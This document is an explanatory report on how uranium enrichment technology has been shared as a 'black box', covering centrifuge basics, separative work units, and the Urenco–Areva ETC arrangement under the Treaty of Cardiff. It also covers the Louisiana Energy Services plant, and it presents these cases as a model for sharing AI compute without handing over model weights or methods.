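# Black-box transfer of enrichment technology and its use as a model for sharing AI compute

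## What an enrichment plant does and what a black-box transfer withholds

A black-box transfer supplies a working plant, or what the plant produces, on terms that keep the recipient from learning how to design and make the critical equipment. Companies and governments have used such transfers for decades in uranium enrichment, which turns natural uranium into fuel for most nuclear power stations. Further enrichment produces the explosive material for a nuclear weapon, so the few states that have mastered the technology tend to sell enrichment services without sharing how the technology works. Holders of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice about what to share with partners, and they can compare their options with the long record of enrichment transfers.

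### How a centrifuge plant works

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, two isotopes, or forms of the element that differ in atomic weight. Uranium-235 does most of the splitting in an ordinary reactor. Enrichment raises its share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so ordinary purification cannot separate them. Their masses differ by 1.27%, and every enrichment process past or present uses that difference, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a reference page from the industry's trade body.

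Today's plants all enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. The uranium arrives as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas at modest temperatures. The gas flows into a rotor, a thin-walled upright cylinder that spins inside a casing pumped free of air. European rotors stand 3 to 5 metres tall and turn 50,000 to 70,000 times a minute, so the wall moves at 400 to 500 metres per second. The spin presses the gas outward with about a million times the force of gravity, and the heavier molecules collect near the wall slightly more than the lighter ones do. A slow vertical circulation inside the rotor carries the lighter fraction towards one end and the heavier fraction towards the other. Fixed tubes there draw off two streams, one slightly richer in uranium-235 than the incoming gas and one slightly poorer.

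Enrichment plants are so large because each centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 1990), a training manual for International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors, describes a typical centrifuge. Natural uranium enters at 0.71% uranium-235 and leaves in two streams, one at 0.87% and the other at 0.58%. The machine also handles only about 1.7 kg of uranium a day. Engineers therefore connect centrifuges in parallel to form a stage with enough flow, and connect stages in series to form a cascade that provides enough enrichment. Each stage passes its richer stream to the next stage and its poorer stream back to the previous one.

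Whitaker's example cascade needs 11 stages to reach 2.87% enrichment. It contains 7,896 centrifuges and delivers 80 kg of product a day. The stage where natural uranium enters has the most centrifuges, because most of the material circulates there, and the top stage has only 102.

A plant needs fewer centrifuges if each one is better, and the valuable secrets are about how to make them better. A centrifuge's output grows in proportion to the length of its rotor and much more steeply with the rotor's speed. The strength of the rotor wall relative to its weight limits the speed. A long rotor has to pass through speeds at which it vibrates violently, and the vibration may destroy it before it reaches full speed. The gas inside is extremely corrosive, which narrows the choice of materials. The manufacturer must also make thousands of machines so alike that their gas streams match when they run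 side by side. Design know-how includes all of this, and some of it is skill that nobody has written down.

### What a separative work unit measures

A kilogram of enriched uranium says little about the effort behind it, since that depends on how far the plant raised the concentration and on how much uranium-235 it left in the waste stream, known as the tails. The industry measures effort in separative work units (SWU). The formula compares what comes out of a cascade with what went in:

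ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms of uranium. Each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream, and V is the value function, which the physicist Paul Dirac derived:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V has no direct physical meaning. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material gets purer in either direction, so highly depleted tails have a high V, as does highly enriched product. Mixing two batches of different enrichment always reduces their total value.

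Take 1 kg of reactor fuel at 4.5%, made from natural uranium (0.711%) with tails at 0.25%. Both the total uranium and the total uranium-235 must balance:

- Feed: F = (0.045 − 0.0025) / (0.00711 − 0.0025) = 9.22 kg
- Tails: W = 9.22 − 1 = 8.22 kg
- Values: V(0.045) = 2.780, V(0.0025) = 5.959, V(0.00711) = 4.869
- Separative work: 2.780 + (8.22 × 5.959) − (9.22 × 4.869) ≈ 6.9 SWU

The customer can use less uranium by buying more enrichment work, or the reverse. According to the World Nuclear Association, a kilogram of fuel enriched to 5% uranium-235 takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kg of feed if the tails contain 0.25% uranium-235, or 8.9 SWU and 9.4 kg of feed if they contain 0.20%.

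SWU measure a plant's yearly capacity and are also what electricity companies buy. A large reactor (1,000 megawatts) needs about 140,000 SWU a year, and a modern European centrifuge supplies 40 to 100 a year. World Nuclear News' *More new capacity online at US uranium enrichment plant* describes an expansion in New Mexico of eight cascades with a combined capacity of 700,000 SWU, enough for five such reactors. At the European figures, each cascade would hold about 900 to 2,200 centrifuges.

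### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

The New Mexico plant belongs to Urenco, one of the world's largest enrichment companies and the source of much of the Western experience with black boxes. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970 to pool their centrifuge work, and Urenco was founded in 1971. The treaty, published by the UK government as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), sets up a Joint Committee in which each government has one vote and decisions must be unanimous. All three governments must agree before any information from the collaboration, licence to use it or equipment can leave their countries. They also promise that their joint companies will not produce weapons-grade uranium for weapons, and they accept international inspection. These rules did not prevent A. Q. Khan from taking Urenco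 designs to Pakistan in the 1970s. The company has still kept growing. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) lists an increase at the Almelo plant alone from 5.1 million SWU a year in 2025 to about 6.6 million by 2030.

### What a partner can receive

A country or company may get any of three things from an enrichment supplier, and the differences between them matter more than the word "sharing" suggests.

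The least a partner can receive is the plant's output, either as enriched uranium or as a right to buy it. The partner enters the cascade hall only as a visitor. Eurodif, a French plant that ran from 1979 to 2012, had owners in France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran. According to the World Nuclear Association, the foreign owners had a claim on part of the product but no access to the technology, and Iran had trouble getting even the product. Russia's international centre at Angarsk follows the same principle. Its shareholders may pay for new cascades, but the PIR Center's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk and International Assurances of Supply* (2022) states that Russian know-how will not pass to them in any case.

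A partner may instead operate a plant. The partner's staff connect the gas cylinders, set the flows and respond when machines fail. They gain commercially valuable operating know-how, none of which requires rotor drawings.

Finally, a partner may become able to build centrifuges itself. It then no longer needs the supplier and can put its next plant wherever it likes.

A black-box transfer gives a partner the output of an enrichment plant, or lets it operate one, without giving it the ability to build one. The term "black box" fits operation best, because the partner has the machines on its own site but cannot learn what is inside them. The operator need not be foreign. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, explain that Urenco runs its own plants this way, with the design know-how held by a separate centrifuge maker, the Enrichment Technology Company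 (ETC), which Urenco half owns. They add that the boxes have some "gray" areas, since safety regulators and the people who build the centrifuges need to know a limited amount about the design. How well a black box protects the design therefore depends on how many people fall under such exceptions.

Suppliers accept this trouble both to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states (non-proliferation) and to protect their commercial advantage. A customer that can make its own centrifuges stops buying SWU and may start selling its own, and the Almelo governments wrote into their treaty that they wanted a "competitive position" against other sources of enriched uranium. Secrecy serves both aims, so suppliers usually don't have to say which one a given rule is for. The two aims can conflict, however. An owner who cared only about money would license the design to anyone who paid enough,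 but the Almelo treaty's unanimity rule leaves that decision with governments.

Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a paper for an international commission on disarmament, judged the black box a viable way to use sensitive technology without spreading sensitive information. He was much less sure that the companies and states holding the technology would support new multinational plants on that basis. He thought they had little incentive to hand their existing plants to an untried institution.

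### Copying and misuse

Withholding the design prevents copying. It does not prevent misuse, because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium.

All the machines in a cascade are physically identical, as Whitaker points out, and an observer cannot tell by looking at them how enriched the gas inside is. An operator who wants higher enrichment can feed the plant's product back in and run it through again. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp explain in Physics Today (2008) that this is quick because each machine holds only a few grams of gas and the cascade has few stages, so it settles into a new state soon after the feed changes. A plant built for fuel could begin producing highly enriched uranium within days, even if its operator did not know how to make a rotor.

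Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it is fit for a reactor. Boyer (2014) calculated in *Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a set of slides from the Los Alamos laboratory, that reaching 3.5% enrichment takes 61% of the separative work needed to reach 90%. The later steps take less work because they have far less material to process. A tonne of natural uranium gives 120 to 130 kg of reactor fuel but only 5.6 kg of weapons-grade metal.

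A plant sized to fuel one large reactor could instead make enough highly enriched uranium for about 25 weapons a year. Such a plant provides 140,000 SWU a year, and Whitaker's rule of thumb is 200 SWU for a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%. It could therefore make about 700 kg a year, containing 630 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors treat 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as the amount that matters for a weapon. Wood and his colleagues also refer to dozens of weapons a year in Physics Today.

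Although a purchased plant is already this dangerous, preventing copying still matters because a purchased plant's location is known, while a copied plant can be secret. Wood, Glaser and Kemp note that a centrifuge plant draws about as much power per square metre as a food-service business and leaks almost no gas, so it is impractical to find from a distance unless someone already knows where to look. A supplier that keeps the design from its partner removes one route to a hidden plant and leaves inspectors to monitor the declared one.

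The inspectors' task is to detect misuse early enough for other governments to react. They cannot stop it themselves. According to Boyer, they look for enrichment above the declared level, missing uranium, and extra fuel-grade uranium made from unreported feed. They weigh and sample cylinders, wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched particles, and may demand entry to the cascade hall at two hours' notice. The black box complicates these visits because the hall is full of equipment whose design is secret, so the operator and the agency have to negotiate in advance what an inspector may see. A state could also misuse the plant openly. An expert group reporting to the IAEA in 2005 described a country that acquires enrichment for peaceful use, gives the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires for withdrawal, and then uses the plant for weapons.

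### The same question for AI

AI has counterparts to most of these terms. Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips in data centres, and customers rent time on it much as electricity companies buy SWU. Developers use compute for training, which adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, and then for running the finished model. The model weights are the file of numbers that training produces, and the file is enough to run a copy of the model on suitable hardware. The methods are the training code, data recipes and research knowledge used to produce it. Under hosted access, a partner sends queries to a model and receives answers while the weights stay with the technology holder. Hosted access resembles buying the output of an enrichment plant, running protected weights in a partner's data centre resembles operating one, and having the methods resembles being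 able to build one. The analogy is weaker for the weights, because a partner who can read a weights file can copy it very easily without understanding how it was made, while owning a centrifuge does not enable anyone to make another. The question is whether a state or company can give partners real use of AI compute while denying them both the weights and the methods, and how much protection against misuse would remain if it succeeded.

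## How ETC supplied Georges Besse II without revealing its centrifuge design

In the early 2000s, France had nuclear weapons and 58 power reactors but no centrifuge fit for a commercial enrichment plant. Areva, a state-controlled company whose fuel business now trades as Orano, gained a supply of centrifuges by buying half of ETC, which makes them for Areva's competitor Urenco. The terms of the purchase kept the centrifuge design hidden from Areva.

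### Why Areva turned to a competitor

Areva enriched uranium at the Eurodif plant, also known as Georges Besse, at Tricastin in the Rhône valley, using gaseous diffusion, an older process than the centrifuge. Compressors push uranium hexafluoride through a porous membrane, and the molecules that contain uranium-235 get through slightly more often because they are lighter and move faster. Each membrane enriches the gas so little that it takes about 1,400 stages to reach 3% to 4% uranium-235, compared with 10 to 20 in a centrifuge plant.

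All that compression takes a lot of electricity. The European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.3099* (2004), the decision that cleared Areva's deal with Urenco, gives about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU for diffusion and about 50 for modern centrifuges. At the diffusion rate, the roughly 9 million SWU that Eurodif delivered in 2002 would have taken 22.5 terawatt-hours, an average of nearly 2,600 megawatts. Pintat (2005), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, told the French Senate that three of the four reactors at the neighbouring power station supplied only Eurodif, and that electricity made up about 60% of its enrichment cost. The plant was also getting old, since its builders had expected it to last 25 years from the late 1970s. Pintat gave about 2015 as the practical limit, although the Commission noted that Areva had at times said publicly that the plant could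 run into the early 2020s.

Areva could have built another diffusion plant without further research, but its electricity bill would have stayed high. The Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), France's atomic research agency, spent years on laser enrichment, which looked promising until outside experts concluded in July 2000 that it would not be competitive in time. The CEA had also worked on centrifuges but stopped in 1978. Areva and Urenco told the Commission that a new French centrifuge programme would take 10 to 15 years to reach industrial feasibility. The Commission thought it extremely unlikely that the resulting machine would match Urenco's, which engineers had been improving for more than thirty years.

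Areva also talked to JNFL, Japan's enrichment company, before choosing Urenco as the cheapest, quickest and least risky option. France had once made highly enriched uranium for its own weapons, but it still preferred to pay a competitor for the use of centrifuges, which gives some indication of how much design know-how is worth.

Urenco wanted a return on its past research and more customers for its centrifuges. Remiller (2005) warned the National Assembly in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* that without this deal Urenco would very probably have turned to USEC, the American enrichment company, which also competed with Areva.

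### What Urenco moved into ETC

Urenco and Areva signed their agreements on 24 November 2003. Urenco transferred to ETC the factories, intellectual property, money and staff needed to design and make centrifuges, and kept its enrichment plants in a separate subsidiary. Areva would then buy 50% of ETC, and the two owners would keep competing to sell separative work units (SWU). ETC held the technology, and Urenco and Areva bought centrifuges from it to operate.

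Areva did not disclose what it paid for the shares, though Pintat found an advance of €150 million in its 2003 accounts. Areva also had to buy the centrifuges and pay ETC a royalty based on the production capacity of the machines delivered. In return, it received a non-exclusive licence to use the technology.

Pintat insisted that this was a licence to operate and not a transfer of technology. But he also wrote that ETC would provide all the information and know-how needed to design, build and operate the new plant. The two statements are compatible if that know-how covered the plant but not the design of the centrifuges. Areva had to know what its buildings, pipes and power supply must provide for the centrifuges, but it could learn that without learning how to make a rotor. The European Commission wrote more loosely of a transfer of centrifuge technology to Areva. It was interested in whether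 Areva would be able to enrich uranium cheaply, which Areva could do by using the centrifuges without understanding their design.

Urenco accepted the same restriction as Areva. The two companies had left the question of access open in a 2002 memorandum, according to a December 2005 article in the trade newsletter NuclearFuel. The terms they agreed in 2003 denied both of them direct access to centrifuge design information. Urenco, which had developed the centrifuge, would now be a customer for it. One advantage of this rule was that Areva could hardly object to a restriction that also applied to its competitor.

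### The Treaty of Cardiff

The Treaty of Almelo forbade any transfer of the technology to another country without a special agreement between governments, so a contract between companies was not enough. France could have joined the treaty, but Remiller explained that this would have required substantially rewriting it, because some of its clauses did not fit the arrangement with Areva. The governments therefore negotiated a separate treaty modelled on it, which France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom signed in Cardiff on 12 July 2005.

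In the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord* (2005), the French government told parliament that the companies' agreements would lapse unless the treaty took effect by 31 December 2005. Germany and Britain ratified the treaty quickly, according to Hibbs and Rengifo, but Dutch lawmakers, who remembered A. Q. Khan's theft, debated the proliferation risks at length. The treaty did not take effect until 1 July 2006, but the companies still completed the deal. On 3 July, Areva (2006) announced its purchase of half of ETC.

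The treaty text, in the UK Government's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007), defines classified information to include documents, drawings, electronic files and information "incorporated in centrifuge plant equipment and components". A person who may not read the drawing of a rotor therefore may not examine the finished rotor either.

Article VII.2 requires each government to ensure that present and future shareholders of ETC do not get access to classified information because of their shares. The rule also covers indirect shareholders, such as investors in Urenco or Areva. It allows access on other grounds. Hibbs and Rengifo say that in practice the owners get only the information they need to run their plants safely.

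An operator that can neither make its centrifuges nor see how they work depends on the supplier for every expansion. Article II.6 protects the operator by preserving the right of ETC's owners, Urenco and Areva, to receive as many centrifuges from ETC as they certify are necessary for their plants. Article II.7 adds that ETC may not discriminate between customers or plants within the four countries. Without these clauses, Areva could have closed its diffusion plant and then found that ETC was filling Urenco's orders first.

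ETC's owners, Urenco and Areva, may pursue centrifuge research for commercial use outside ETC only if they have first offered the project to ETC and it has declined (Article II.3). The governments accepted the same limit on themselves in Article II.2. Even after ETC declines, whoever carries out the project must offer it the results before using them, and ETC then has four months to accept. Article II.10 also requires the governments to help transfer to ETC any centrifuge technology that arises in a plant using its machines. Suppliers of a black box usually worry about what the operator will learn from running it, and this treaty gives the supplier a claim on that knowledge.

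Article III sets up a Quadripartite Committee in which each government has one representative and one vote. The committee must approve any transfer of ETC's technology outside the four countries, any change in control of ETC, and ETC's choice of factory sites. It can also issue binding directives to ETC. Because every decision must be unanimous, France gained a veto over exports of the technology, even though its own enrichment company may not inspect it.

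In addition to the secrecy rules against copying, two clauses address misuse. France must ensure that no operator of an ETC-equipped plant on its territory makes weapons-grade uranium for weapons (Article IV.2), and any such plant must remain under IAEA safeguards (Article V.2). The Non-Proliferation Treaty alone would not require France, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, to accept inspection of its civil plants. France gave up little in practice because, as Pintat pointed out, it had already stopped producing material for weapons and closed its plant for highly enriched uranium at Pierrelatte.

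The treaty runs for 30 years, until mid-2036, and then renews for ten years at a time unless one of the governments gives a year's notice. If one withdraws, the articles on peaceful use, safeguards and secrecy stay in force for every government, including the one that left, until they agree on replacements.

### Who may know the design

Annex II of the treaty contains the rules for individuals. Anyone who wants information graded confidential or higher needs a security clearance from the relevant national agency and a need to know that particular information. People from outside the four countries can have it only if the Quadripartite Committee agrees. Visitors to a restricted area need written accreditation in advance, which states how long it lasts, what it covers and the highest grade of secret they may see. Staff must register documents graded secret or top secret and check once a year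 that none are missing. If someone loses classified information, or the authorities have reason to suspect a leak, the national agency must tell the committee and the other three agencies, investigate, and report what it has done to prevent a repeat.

French nationals are eligible under these rules. Remiller lists clearing French citizens who work on the project among the duties of France's national agency, a role that went to the office of the senior defence official in the economy ministry. A cleared French engineer who works on rotors at ETC may see rotor drawings, but an engineer who runs a cascade hall may not, whether French and working for Areva or British and working for Urenco.

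The barrier therefore separates people by company and job, rather than by nation as in the popular picture of a black box, and citizenship matters only as a condition of entry. The French state was part of the arrangement, with a seat on the committee and the power to clear its own citizens. France already had nuclear weapons, so the other governments were not trying to keep it from acquiring them. The secrecy protected Urenco's commercial lead and limited the number of people from whom a third country could steal the design.

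A barrier between jobs can fail when people change jobs, because they remember what they have learned. The need-to-know rule limits how much any one person can take with them, but a sealed casing does not stop former colleagues from sharing what they already know.

### What the European Commission changed

France, Germany and Sweden asked the European Commission to examine the merger. In its decision of 6 October 2004, the Commission considered whether two competitors that shared a centrifuge maker would still compete.

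Areva and Urenco together held more than 80% of the enrichment market in the European Community and more than 40% worldwide. The Commission calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of 4,320 for the Community, which it considered very high. The index measures market concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000.

Its argument started from the way centrifuges work. Once a centrifuge is spinning, operators should keep it spinning for the rest of its life, because a restart may damage it. Centrifuges are also expensive to buy and cheap to run, so owners keep them going at full capacity, and Urenco's plants operated at 90% to 100%. The number of centrifuges an owner has therefore largely determines how much enrichment it sells. Customers can't easily cut back when prices rise. Most told the Commission that they would order only 2% less if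 prices rose by 5%. Two suppliers with most of the market could therefore earn more by jointly limiting capacity than by competing for each other's customers.

Under ETC's original shareholders' agreement, budgets, large investments and new sales contracts would all have required the agreement of directors from both owners, so each owner could have blocked the other's purchase of machines. The directors would also have learned how many centrifuges each company planned to buy. Areva and Urenco had proposed confidentiality guidelines, but the Commission did not believe that a director could forget at one company what he had learned at the other. Each director's salary also came from the owner that had appointed him, not from ETC.

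The companies made three commitments to win approval:

- **Orders for machines.** ETC's executives, and not its board, decide on new contracts to supply centrifuges to an owner beyond those already in ETC's budget or business plan. The contract must be on normal commercial terms and must have the approval of the government committees. The extra investment that ETC needs to make in its own factories must also stay below a limit, which the published decision gives only as less than €20 million.
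- **Firewalls.** ETC's executives may have no contractual ties to either owner, and its directors may have no responsibility for selling enrichment. Neither group may pass commercially sensitive information to the owners. ETC must keep its factories separate from the owners' plants, and its auditors check that the rules are followed.
- **Prices.** Both owners give the details of their enrichment contracts to the Euratom Supply Agency, which oversees nuclear fuel supply in the Community. If prices looked too high, the agency could allow more imports of Russian enriched uranium.

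The first commitment removed each owner's veto over the other's growth. It left the governments' veto in place, which the Commission accepted because the governments needed it for non-proliferation. The Commission could not check the figures behind the investment limit in depth because they were classified.

The firewalls have an exception. ETC and its owners may exchange commercially sensitive information for project management and technical support, since a supplier needs to know how large a plant will be and when it has to open. The rule about directors was also fairly narrow. It barred those with operational duties in marketing and sales. When Areva's purchase went through, ETC's chairman was Bart Le Blanc, Urenco's finance director, and a finance director can know a great deal about a company's plans without having marketing or sales duties.

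The commitment on prices has become weaker. It relied on Russian supply to limit what the two Western companies could charge, and Europe now wants to buy less from Russia.

The treaty keeps centrifuge designs from reaching the operators, and the merger commitments keep each operator from learning the other's business plans through ETC. Their aims differ, but both depend on keeping ETC's staff separate from its owners.

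### How the machines reached the plant

Paul Dawson, then ETC's head of business analysis, planning and strategy, described the physical side of the arrangement at a conference in Versailles in December 2005. NuclearFuel reported his remarks on 19 December. The French anti-nuclear campaign Réseau "Sortir du nucléaire" reprinted the article in a 2009 press release, *François Fillon visite l'usine Georges-Besse2 au Tricastin*, to embarrass Areva by showing that France was paying for a technology it did not possess.

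Dawson said the French plant would use the TC-21, a new centrifuge taller than Urenco's standard TC-12. Industry sources told NuclearFuel that its separative power was more than twice as high. Areva would therefore get a better machine than those in Urenco's existing plants, but it would not find out how the machine worked. Dawson said everything interesting in a centrifuge plant was "inside the covers of the machines", which Areva would not see. ETC would protect the design during production and assembly, and Areva would not learn how to build a TC-21 while setting up the plant. Urenco's planned American plant would follow the same model.

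ETC made the components in its German and Dutch workshops and did the final assembly at Tricastin, in a building that Areva had put up for the purpose. Enerzine reported that Areva handed over the keys in February 2008 and that ETC's subsidiary ET France was to start assembling centrifuges there that summer. ETC therefore had its own premises on its customer's site. Under the treaty's rules on visits, nobody could enter an area containing classified parts without the right clearance and accreditation, not even employees of the company that owned the land.

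On-site assembly brings open centrifuges and loose components, the industry's most sensitive objects, close to people who are not supposed to see them. Hibbs and Rengifo found that the assembly workers are one of the "gray" areas in ETC's black boxes.

ETC's contracts with Areva covered entire cascades, along with services for building and operating the plant. Because Areva bought groups of centrifuges that were ready to enrich uranium, it did not need to match individual machines to each other, a skill that centrifuge makers guard.

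### How a sealed machine stays sealed

According to the European Commission, the centrifuges are designed to run continuously for their whole life without maintenance. If they needed regular repair, the supplier would have to keep its own mechanics on site permanently to hide the design from the operator. Because operators have no routine reason to open a casing, opening one is a clear sign that something is wrong.

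The treaty does not specify who removes a failed centrifuge from its cascade, but its definition of classified information covers broken rotors as well as working ones. Anyone who handles the parts needs clearance, or the casing has to stay shut until the machine reaches someone who has it. The merger papers list the "declassification" of centrifuges as part of ETC's business, alongside their design and manufacture and work on decommissioning plants. ETC's responsibility for the secret can therefore continue after a machine has stopped enriching uranium. According to NuclearFuel, the Chinese operator of the centrifuge plants that Russia built in China did not see any components, even during removal.

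The operating staff still learn a good deal. They can see the height, number and arrangement of the casings. They control the gas that goes in and know how much enriched uranium comes out. Orano told visitors to the site that the product leaves the cascades as a gas, which the staff turn into a solid in containers for shipment. Over the years, the staff also learn how many machines fail and how the plant behaves when they do.

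An operator can use these facts to calculate the average performance of a centrifuge by dividing the plant's separative work by the number of machines. If each centrifuge provides 100 SWU a year, the top of the usual European range, a plant of 7.5 million SWU a year would contain 75,000 of them. A competitor could learn from the result how good the machine is, which is commercially useful, and an engineer might see what is possible. But neither could learn from it how to make the rotor wall or how to produce tens of thousands of rotors that behave alike.

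Dawson's account calls for some caution because he was speaking for the seller, had a reason to be reassuring, and spoke more than two years before ETC received its building at Tricastin. Earlier in 2005, market sources in the Urenco countries had questioned why Urenco would share its know-how with a competitor that had no other near-term future in enrichment. Urenco replied that Areva would receive a black box. Dawson's remarks are good evidence of what the companies intended, but they can't show whether anyone at Tricastin later learned more than they were supposed to.

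### The plant and its extension

According to consultation papers from Orano (2023), Areva decided in February 2005 to build 7.5 million SWU of yearly capacity first, with an option to reach 11 million later. It put the cost at about €3 billion. Pintat reported that more than half of this was for ETC's cascades and that the rest, for buildings and other equipment, came to about €100 million a year over ten years. That implies roughly €2 billion for the cascades, whose insides the buyer could not examine.

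French authorities licensed Georges Besse II in April 2007 for up to 8.2 million SWU a year and a maximum enrichment of 6%, World Nuclear News reported. Areva had hoped to start production in 2008, but the first cascade began turning in 2009, in the southern of the plant's two units. The plant officially opened in December 2010, and Eurodif shut down in June 2012. Georges Besse II reached its full capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year in 2016, as Areva had originally planned. At 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, it needs about 43 megawatts, a small fraction of one reactor's output.

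Orano is now using much of the option that Areva kept open in 2005. Its board approved an extension in October 2023, and the company laid the foundation stone on 10 October 2024. The project costs about €1.7 billion and will add 2.5 million SWU, bringing the total to 10 million, according to Orano's *Laying of the Foundation Stone of the Georges Besse 2 Plant Extension*. Four new modules will join the existing fourteen, and World Nuclear News' *Uranium enrichers mark expansion milestones* describes their technology as the same. The European Investment Bank has lent €400 million. Orano's *Progress on Georges Besse 2 plant extension project* presents the extension as a way to reduce Europe's reliance on Russian enriched uranium and calls the technology "wholly European" rather than French. The new modules should start up in stages from 2028 and be complete in 2030, according to L'Echo du Mardi's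 *Georges Besse II la tour Eiffel de l'uranium se métamorphose*.

Japanese and Korean companies own shares in the holding company for the Tricastin enrichment business, and Orano has thanked them for supporting the extension. The black-box arrangement makes such investors easier to accept because Orano has no centrifuge design to show them, and their nationals could not receive classified information without the consent of all four governments.

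In 2025 and 2026, both of ETC's owners wanted centrifuges from it, because Urenco was expanding at the same time as the French plant. The French extension and Urenco's planned growth at Almelo would together add about 4 million SWU of yearly capacity by 2030, not counting Urenco's other sites. That would take 40,000 centrifuges even if each provided 100 SWU a year.

If ETC's workshops cannot keep up with orders, the treaty forbids it to favour one owner's plant over the other's. The merger commitments allow ETC's executives to accept an additional order without board approval, but only while investment in ETC's own factories stays under a limit, which is itself below €20 million. Above that limit, the board decides, and Urenco's and Orano's directors can each block machines for the other company.

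## How the Louisiana Energy Services plant screened information in both directions

Urenco and its three governments agreed terms for a black-box plant in the United States more than a decade before France gained the use of their centrifuge. The United States, like France, already had nuclear weapons, but American law complicated the arrangement because it classifies information about enrichment by its content, no matter who produced it. Readings from Urenco's own centrifuges could therefore become American secrets that Urenco was not free to receive, so the governments needed rules for information leaving the United States as well as entering it.

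### From Louisiana to New Mexico

Urenco won its first American customer, Boston Edison, in 1984, after the US Department of Energy first allowed power companies to order fuel from abroad. Public Citizen's *Urenco Limited* (2004), a critical profile by an American campaign group, describes what followed. In 1987 Urenco hired the engineering company Fluor to estimate the cost of a centrifuge plant in the United States. In June 1989 it joined Fluor's subsidiary Fluor Daniel and three electricity companies in a venture called Louisiana Energy Services (LES). Urenco was to hold about 47%, Duke Power about 29%, Fluor Daniel about 13%, and Northern States Power and Louisiana Power & Light less than 10% each. The partners planned to spend $750 million on the first privately owned enrichment plant in the country.

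The partners chose a site at Homer, in northern Louisiana. The Dutch economics minister told parliament that construction could begin in 1992 and that the plant could be running by the end of 1996, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Samenwerking Urenco-VS*. Local opponents formed Citizens Against Nuclear Trash and joined the licensing case. In 1997 a licensing board of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected the application. The board questioned whether the country needed the plant and agreed with the opponents that the location, very close to two mainly African-American communities, raised issues of environmental racism. The partners gave up the following year.

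Urenco later revived LES with Westinghouse and affiliates of the power companies Exelon, Entergy and Duke Energy. They first tried to build the plant in Tennessee, where the county commission adopted restrictions stricter than the federal ones. In September 2003 they moved the project to Lea County, New Mexico. By April 2004 Urenco owned 70.5% of LES.

The plant, near the town of Eunice, received its NRC licence in 2006 and began enriching uranium in 2010. Urenco now owns all of it and calls it Urenco USA, although the licence is in the name of Louisiana Energy Services, LLC. The plant could supply between 4 and 5 million SWU a year before its current expansion, which adds 700,000.

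### What the American partners were denied

The American partners in LES were to own part of a working plant without learning to make the machines in it. The Dutch government explained the plan to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting*, a memorandum on the 1992 agreement with the United States. Urenco would make the centrifuges in its European factories, have its technicians supervise their installation at LES, and take on obligations to LES for the technical running of the plant. Fluor Daniel could construct the buildings and the electricity companies could buy the output, but none of them had a part in making the centrifuges.

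The agreement itself, which Germany printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994), is less explicit. It allows the transfer of centrifuge technology to the joint venture to "establish, construct and operate" the plant, and it does not mention manufacturing centrifuges. But it has no clause like the one in the later Treaty of Cardiff that prevents shareholders from gaining access to classified information by virtue of their shares. The design was protected because Urenco kept its factories in Europe and because the agreement limited classified information to authorised individuals. The agreement did not bar an engineer from Duke Power from receiving that information, but he would have needed authorisation and Urenco would have needed a reason to share it.

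The Dutch memorandum describes three phases in which Urenco would release its secrets as its partners committed themselves. After the companies signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding in June 1989, Urenco could send only information with the lowest security grade, under an exchange of letters between the NRC and the committee of the three Urenco governments. Once the companies had agreed on the commercial basis in spring 1990, Urenco could send information up to the highest grade, which LES needed for its licence application and the plant's specifications. The centrifuges would come only after LES had a licence, the partners had decided to build and a full agreement between the governments was in force.

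### The rules for information entering the United States

The second phase required a treaty. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Three Governments* (1990) took effect when the governments signed it on 11 April 1990 and was to last one year while they negotiated a fuller agreement. They missed that deadline and, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes between the Three Governments* (1993), then extended the interim agreement until its successor took effect. They signed the successor in Washington on 24 July 1992, and it entered into force on 1 February 1995.

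Under both agreements, the Europeans deliver classified information first to the regulator, the NRC, by diplomatic bag or another agreed secure channel. The NRC must protect it at least as well as the governments that released it do, and may not lower its classification without the consent of the agency that represents the three Urenco governments. The 1992 agreement also requires the NRC to assign it an American security grade. According to the Dutch memorandum, this was necessary because foreign information has legal protection in the United States only if the responsible agency has registered it and marked it with an American grade. The lowest European grade has no American equivalent, so the NRC has to mark documents with that grade "Confidential", one step higher. American secrets generally lose their classification automatically after a set time, but the Europeans do not allow this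 for centrifuge data.

The 1990 agreement limits access to "authorized individuals". The 1992 agreement requires either the NRC or one of the three national security agencies to authorise each person, so a company cannot obtain access for its staff as a group. The effect is much the same as requiring clearances, though neither agreement uses the word "clearance" in these clauses.

The promise of peaceful use in the 1990 agreement covered only the classified information. The 1992 agreement extended it to the technology, the equipment, the plant, the uranium in it and any enriched uranium it produces. The promise also covers material made using that enriched uranium, so the United States may not use plutonium from a reactor that ran on the plant's fuel in a weapon. The Dutch government noted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not strictly require such a promise from a nuclear-weapon state,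 but that all four governments wanted one.

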